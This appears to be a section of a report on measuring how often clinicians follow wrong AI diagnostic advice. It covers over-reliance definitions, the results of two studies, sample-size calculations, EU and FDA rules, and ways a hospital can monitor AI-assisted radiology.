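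Researchers define over-reliance in different ways, so their percentages are hard to compare. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that ten of 22 studies used an older definition, which counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer's definition, which leaves out cases where the person was already wrong before the advice. With system A, over-reliance is 52% by the older definition (12 induced errors and 40 false confirmations in 100 cases of wrong advice) and 20% by Schemmer's (12 induced errors in 60 cases). A study that uses Schemmer's definition therefore has to report false confirmations separately. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people, so the review is weak evidence of typical rates among clinicians.

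### Why readings without AI are necessary

The cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so clinicians will get many of them wrong whatever the AI suggests. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. In April and May 2025, 13 family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it still produced diagnoses, but the physicians couldn't see them.

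When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 40.4% where they couldn't. Without the consultations where the suggestion was hidden, a reader might have blamed the AI for every match. The difference was 17 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance.

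The published counts also allow a fuller comparison. The first and last rows below come from subtracting one count from another, on the assumption that a correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the AI was also right.

| | AI's suggestion visible | AI's suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician's first diagnosis right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| AI wrong: physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
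| AI wrong: physician's first diagnosis right | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestion made physicians 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to give the same diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. They don't seem to have been very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion were less likely to reach the right diagnosis. This is weak evidence of harm, because the comparison involves only 20 correct diagnoses and doesn't account for each physician seeing many patients.

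On average, the AI helped the physicians. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The gain might be smaller in practice because physicians in the study couldn't look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The physicians didn't record an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the study can't show which errors the AI corrected and which it caused. It can only compare the two groups' overall results.

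The study also shows why researchers should measure physicians' skill and case difficulty on separate readings from those used to measure the AI's effect. The AI seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 on the easiest. It also seemed to help the weakest physicians most. But Cusacovich and colleagues judged both difficulty and ability from the same consultations without AI that they compared with the consultations with AI. If physicians without AI happened to do well on a case, the case counted as easy, and physicians with AI were then likely to look worse on it. The researchers treat these results as ideas for further study.

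### The number of readings needed

Suppose clinicians follow wrong advice 20% of the time with one system and 40% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 80 readings with wrong advice in each group. The total number of readings depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| AI error rate | Readings needed in each group |
|---|---|
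| 30% | about 270 |
| 5% | about 1,600 |
| 1% | about 8,000 |

These figures assume that every reading is independent, but a radiologist who follows one piece of wrong advice is probably more likely to follow the next. If each radiologist contributes eight readings with wrong advice and the correlation between them is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many readings. At a 5% error rate, that is about 2,700 in each group. The study would need ten times that number to detect the same difference among patients who make up a tenth of the sample, unless the researchers deliberately included more of those patients.

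The primary-care simulation had only about 50 consultations with wrong advice in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 28 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 17-point difference, it would have needed about 135 consultations with wrong advice in each group, or roughly 360 consultations per group in total at that AI's error rate. Its nonsignificant result therefore doesn't mean that the wrong suggestions were harmless.

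Researchers usually keep studies affordable by adding errors to the AI's advice. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Adding errors gives a better estimate of how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but it makes the AI look less useful on average.

In Schemmer's own experiment, for example, lay people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. The researchers selected the reviews so that half the AI's answers were wrong. Among people who saw the advice without explanations, adoption of right advice was 30% and resistance to wrong advice was 72%. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% alone to 53.9% with the advice.

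At the AI's usual accuracy of 86%, the same two reliance rates would have raised the clinicians' accuracy by about nine points, assuming that their errors were unrelated to the AI's. A hospital can combine these rates with the AI's real error rate, so they can be more useful to it than the average result.

This calculation also assumes that people respond to wrong advice the same way however often they see it. Clinicians who see an AI fail on three cases in ten may become suspicious and resist its mistakes better than they would in practice. Withholding the correct answers until the end of the study would make this less likely but would not rule it out. The direct test described earlier could check for it, because two groups see the same wrong advice, one from a more accurate system and the other from a less accurate one. If the more accurate system were wrong 5% of the time, its group would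 need about 1,600 readings, even before adjusting for clinicians who each contribute several readings.

### Errors in the reference answers

All these counts depend on knowing the correct answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the results change when experts disagree about that answer. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays. In the AI session, the students recorded an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels were also used to train the AI.

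The researchers first scored the students against the collection's labels. They then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same X-rays without seeing those labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be borderline. It also found osteoarthritis in five images that the collection labelled healthy.

| Images and reference answers | Corrected errors | Induced errors | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
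|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 images, collection's labels | 184 | 59 | +4.9 |
| 27 clear images, collection's labels | 68 | 33 | +2.5 |
| 27 clear images, panel's labels | 61 | 40 | +1.5 |

The AI corrected about three errors for each one it caused when answers were scored against the collection's labels, but only 1.5 when they were scored against the panel's labels on the clear images. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, where the AI had led students towards the collection's answer. If that answer was wrong, the study counted a student who accepted the AI's mistake as having corrected an error.

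The kind of harm the study found also depended on how the researchers classified borderline images. When they counted these images as healthy, students ended up agreeing with a wrong AI in 354 cases, of which 247 were false alarms. When they counted them as diseased, there were 533 such cases, all of them missed disease. The results of any weighting by severity would depend heavily on this choice.

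The panel's answers may not be better than the collection's. The panel members agreed poorly before they discussed the images, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students had no medical training, so the effect sizes may not apply to clinicians, but changing the reference answers could alter the results of a study of radiologists in the same way. Researchers can reduce the problem by using biopsies or later outcomes where these exist. Otherwise, they can report borderline cases separately and repeat the analysis with a second set of labels.

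### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. The article sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong advice. Awareness of the bias may also not be enough, since knowing how often the AI was wrong didn't protect the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment.

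These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. They will apply to most AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. For stand-alone high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

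The requirements for devices could change again before 2028. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit them where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update: AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

A hospital in the EU already has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendment, it had to ensure that they understood AI well enough. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, describes the new requirement as a duty of effort rather than result.

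In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device. Other decision support can avoid device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its 2026 guidance on decision support. But clinicians can still miss a mistake when they are able to review the basis for a recommendation, as the CORA experiment showed.

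For software that detects abnormalities on radiology images, the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical performance recommends studies with multiple readers and cases, generally comparing readers' performance with and without the software. It allows researchers to include extra cases of disease but warns that this can affect how readers perform. In a draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance by patient group and plan how to monitor it after sale. These documents are recommendations, and a manufacturer could follow the reader-study design and still publish only an average improvement. A hospital choosing software should therefore also ask how many errors the software caused readers to make.

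### What a hospital can monitor

Once the software is installed, a hospital can easily record how often clinicians overrule it, but the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 scans and radiologists correctly overrule it on 16. A year later, they correctly overrule it on only four. Either an update has reduced the AI's errors to five and radiologists still catch 80% of them, or the AI is still wrong on 20 scans and they now catch only 20% of its errors.

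To tell which has happened, the hospital could ask a second radiologist to review a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output or the first radiologist's report. The sample must include scans on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed, since only those can reveal false confirmations. Such reviews take a lot of work when errors are rare. If reviewers find no missed disease in 300 scans that the AI and the first radiologist both called normal, the true rate of missed disease among such scans could still be as high as 1%.

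A hospital can also hide the AI's output on a small random sample of scans until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. She then sees the output before signing the report, so the patient still benefits from the AI. Over time, these readings show whether her unaided accuracy is changing and how she responds to right and wrong advice. However, she may read more carefully when she notices that the output is missing.

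Wrong advice will be rare in any random sample, so the hospital could also insert old scans that the AI is known to have misread, much as Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms into ordinary screening work. If ten radiologists each read eight such scans a year, the hospital would have 80 readings with wrong advice. If the readings are nearly independent, that is about enough to detect whether the share in which radiologists follow the wrong advice rises from 20% one year to 40% the next. Staff would have to make sure that no inserted scan led to a report on a real patient.

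The hospital can list an update's new mistakes, as suggested earlier, by running the new version on stored scans with known outcomes before installing it. If the mistakes mostly affect one kind of patient, the hospital can warn the radiologists or withhold the AI's output for that group.

Some errors become visible only when a patient returns with symptoms, so the hospital also needs to link later diagnoses to the original scan. For each scan, it should keep the AI's output, the software version and the radiologist's decision. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a missed cancer may take a year or two to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't find out whether the AI had missed the cancer too, or whether the radiologist had overruled a correct warning.
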